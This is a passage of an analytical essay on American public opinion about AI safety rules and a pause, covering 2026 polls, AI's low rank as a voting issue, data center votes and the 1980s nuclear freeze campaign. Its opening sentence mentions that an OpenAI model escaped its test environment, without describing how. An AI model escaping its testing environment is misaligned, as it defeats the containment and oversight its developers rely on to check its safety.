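The repeated questions can't show whether opinion changed because an OpenAI model escaped its test environment that summer or because industry leaders called for a slowdown in September. Quinnipiac asked its question for the second time in March, and Annenberg's interviews ended on July 19. Most people in the August focus groups had still not heard about the escape.

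Polls from before and after provide a rough check. In February, 63% of respondents told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and in late September 64% told the Associated Press and NORC much the same. A shift of ten points or more would probably have shown up despite the differences between the two surveys, but they could easily have missed a shift of a few points.

EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 86% of respondents in a Quinnipiac University poll from September 24–27 favored independent safety standards even if they slowed development. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 74% from March because the questions were different. If Quinnipiac repeats its question about government regulation, the result will allow the first direct before-and-after comparison.

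### Where AI ranks when people vote

Legislators have less reason to act on a popular policy if nobody bases their vote on it. How much AI seems to matter to voters depends heavily on how many issues a pollster lets them choose.

In October 2026, the Associated Press and NORC asked about the next Congress's priorities and the issues that mattered most to people's votes. Associated Press reporters Sanders and Catalini (2026) describe the priorities in *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, and EconoTimes gives the figures on votes. Gallup asked about data center construction the same month. In July, Pew asked registered voters to name in their own words the one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to discuss (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

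| Question | AI | Another issue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should be one of Congress's highest priorities | About 40% (new AI laws) | About 80% (cost of living) | Sanders and Catalini |
| Among the most important issues for their vote | 35% | 85% (the economy) | EconoTimes |
| Extremely important to their vote | 30% (data center construction) | 47% (Iran) | EconoTimes |
| The one issue candidates should discuss | Below 4% | 29% (the economy) | Daniller and colleagues |

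More than a third of people include AI when they can choose many issues. On a list of priorities for Congress, new AI laws tied with investigating the Trump administration and ranked ahead of ending military aid to Israel, which about three in ten chose. But very few people name AI when they can name only one issue.

The single-issue question is closer to what a voter faces, because a voter has one vote for a House candidate and must weigh every issue at once. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters said on election day that the economy was the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That leaves at most about three in ten for health care, immigration, the war with Iran, AI and everything else. Gallup's pre-election survey had a similar order at the top, led by the economy, health care and the Iran war (Saad, 2026,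 *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Far more people approve of safety standards than treat AI as a voting priority. If Quinnipiac's 86% and the Associated Press's 35% describe the same public, at least 51% of adults support independent safety standards, even if that means slower development, but don't count AI among the issues that matter most to their vote. A senator who blocked such standards would displease these people but might not lose their votes.

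In April, senior congressional staffers surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) picked the three issues they thought would matter most to voters in the midterms. Only 6% picked AI or data centers, while 93% picked inflation and the cost of living. Staffers may have changed their view since then, because opposition to data centers rose over the summer.

AI is becoming a more important issue to the public. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports on a survey that ranked AI only 29th of 39 issues, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year, and it had passed guns, climate change and abortion. An issue that starts near the bottom has the most room to rise, so the increase doesn't mean AI will soon decide elections.

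#### No party to vote for

Voters who do care about AI have trouble expressing that through their vote, and those who want a pause can't vote for one if neither party offers it. When Pew asked which party people agreed with on AI policy, 22% said the Democrats, 23% the Republicans and 51% neither. No other policy area of the 12 that Daniller and colleagues list had more than 33% for "neither".

Half the public sides with neither party on this issue, but that could change quickly if one party took it up. The other party would then have a reason to oppose it, and the present agreement between Republican and Democratic voters might not last.

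#### What happened in November

The local votes against data centers in November 2026 showed that people will turn out to oppose something visible when they can vote on it directly. Elections for office are a different test, because each candidate also has a party and positions on other issues.

Before the election, supporting local data centers looked like a serious liability for politicians. Pew found that 61% of voters disliked elected officials who supported building data centers nearby, while 8% liked such officials (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026, *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged*). Even among Republican voters, 44% disliked them and 14% liked them.

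On election day, party mattered more than data centers. In CBS News exit polls, most Republicans opposed a data center in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most voters who opposed data centers backed Democrats, but Democrats were already more likely to oppose them, so this doesn't show that the issue changed anyone's vote. Opposition might matter more in a primary, where voters can reject a candidate without helping the other party.

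No published analysis of the midterms appears to have isolated how a candidate's position on a pause or licensing affected the vote. A single defeat, such as Alex Bores's, can't show whether voters disliked his position on AI, saw more advertisements for his rivals or simply preferred someone else. A researcher would need to compare many similar candidates who took different positions. A cheaper method is a conjoint experiment with invented candidates whose party and position on AI vary at random. It would show how many voters a candidate gains by backing a pause, and how many of those voters would cross party lines.

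### When most Americans wanted a nuclear freeze

Short opposing arguments in surveys have barely changed support for a pause, but no survey can reproduce a year of advertisements, lobbying and presidential speeches. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s faced all of these.

In 1980, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed a nuclear freeze, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Within two years the proposal had a mass movement behind it, and in most polls around 70% or more of Americans supported it. In a May 1982 New York Times/CBS News poll, 72% were in favor, but most people would have opposed a freeze that left the Soviet Union stronger. Support for limits on AI is vulnerable in the same way when China might pull ahead.

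That November, voters in nine states decided on freeze measures and passed them in eight, with about 60% of all votes cast in favor. In California, where both sides had campaigned, only 52% voted in favor. California is just one state, though the largest, but its result was 20 points below the national poll. That is a reason not to assume that the two-thirds who now support a pause in polls would vote for one.

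The freeze then went to Congress:

- In August 1982, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202.
- In May 1983, after Democrats had gained seats, the House passed one by 278 to 149. An amendment would have ended the freeze if arms reductions did not follow.
- Three weeks later, the House approved money for the MX, a new long-range nuclear missile.
- In October 1983, the Senate, which Republicans controlled, rejected the freeze by 58 to 40.

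Members of the House could vote for a popular nonbinding resolution and for a new missile in the same month. Congress could do something similar with AI by passing a resolution in favor of a pause, or a law with a distant start date, while leaving developers free to carry on.

President Ronald Reagan defeated the nuclear freeze without turning the public against it. He argued that a freeze would lock in a Soviet advantage, and he offered alternatives that sounded better. He called for deep cuts in nuclear weapons instead of a halt at existing levels, opened talks with the Soviet Union in 1982, and proposed a shield against incoming missiles in 1983. A voter who feared nuclear war could support the freeze and still trust Reagan to deal with the danger. Guardrails could serve as a similar alternative in a debate over an AI pause, because most people who would accept a ban already prefer guardrails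 when pollsters offer that option.

In 1984, the Democratic presidential candidate, Walter Mondale, supported the nuclear freeze, but Reagan won 59% of the vote and 49 states. If 70% of voters still supported a freeze, as polls suggest, at least 29% of voters supported it and voted for Reagan, which would be about half of his voters. Like Republicans who opposed data centers in 2026, they voted for other reasons.

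Overall support for the nuclear freeze stayed stable, but the freeze failed as a voting issue. The movement shrank after 1984, as news coverage shifted to other topics and talks between the superpowers resumed. In 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, and historians still disagree about how much credit the movement deserves.

The nuclear freeze is a single case, so its failure can't show how often popular restrictions fail. In 1963 the Senate voted 80 to 19 to approve a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. One obvious difference is that President John F. Kennedy had negotiated that treaty and campaigned for it, while the freeze faced a president's opposition. The current president also opposes a pause on AI.

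The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because the freeze needed Soviet consent from the start, while Congress could impose a pause on American developers by itself. It is too hopeful in another, because AI companies have more reason to spend heavily against a pause than weapons makers had against a freeze. A pause would stop AI companies from developing their main product, while weapons makers would have kept most of their other business. Events could also keep AI in the news, which did not happen with the arms race after 1984. No nuclear weapon exploded by accident or in war to revive the freeze movement, but AI companies release new models every few months, and any of them could cause the next incident.
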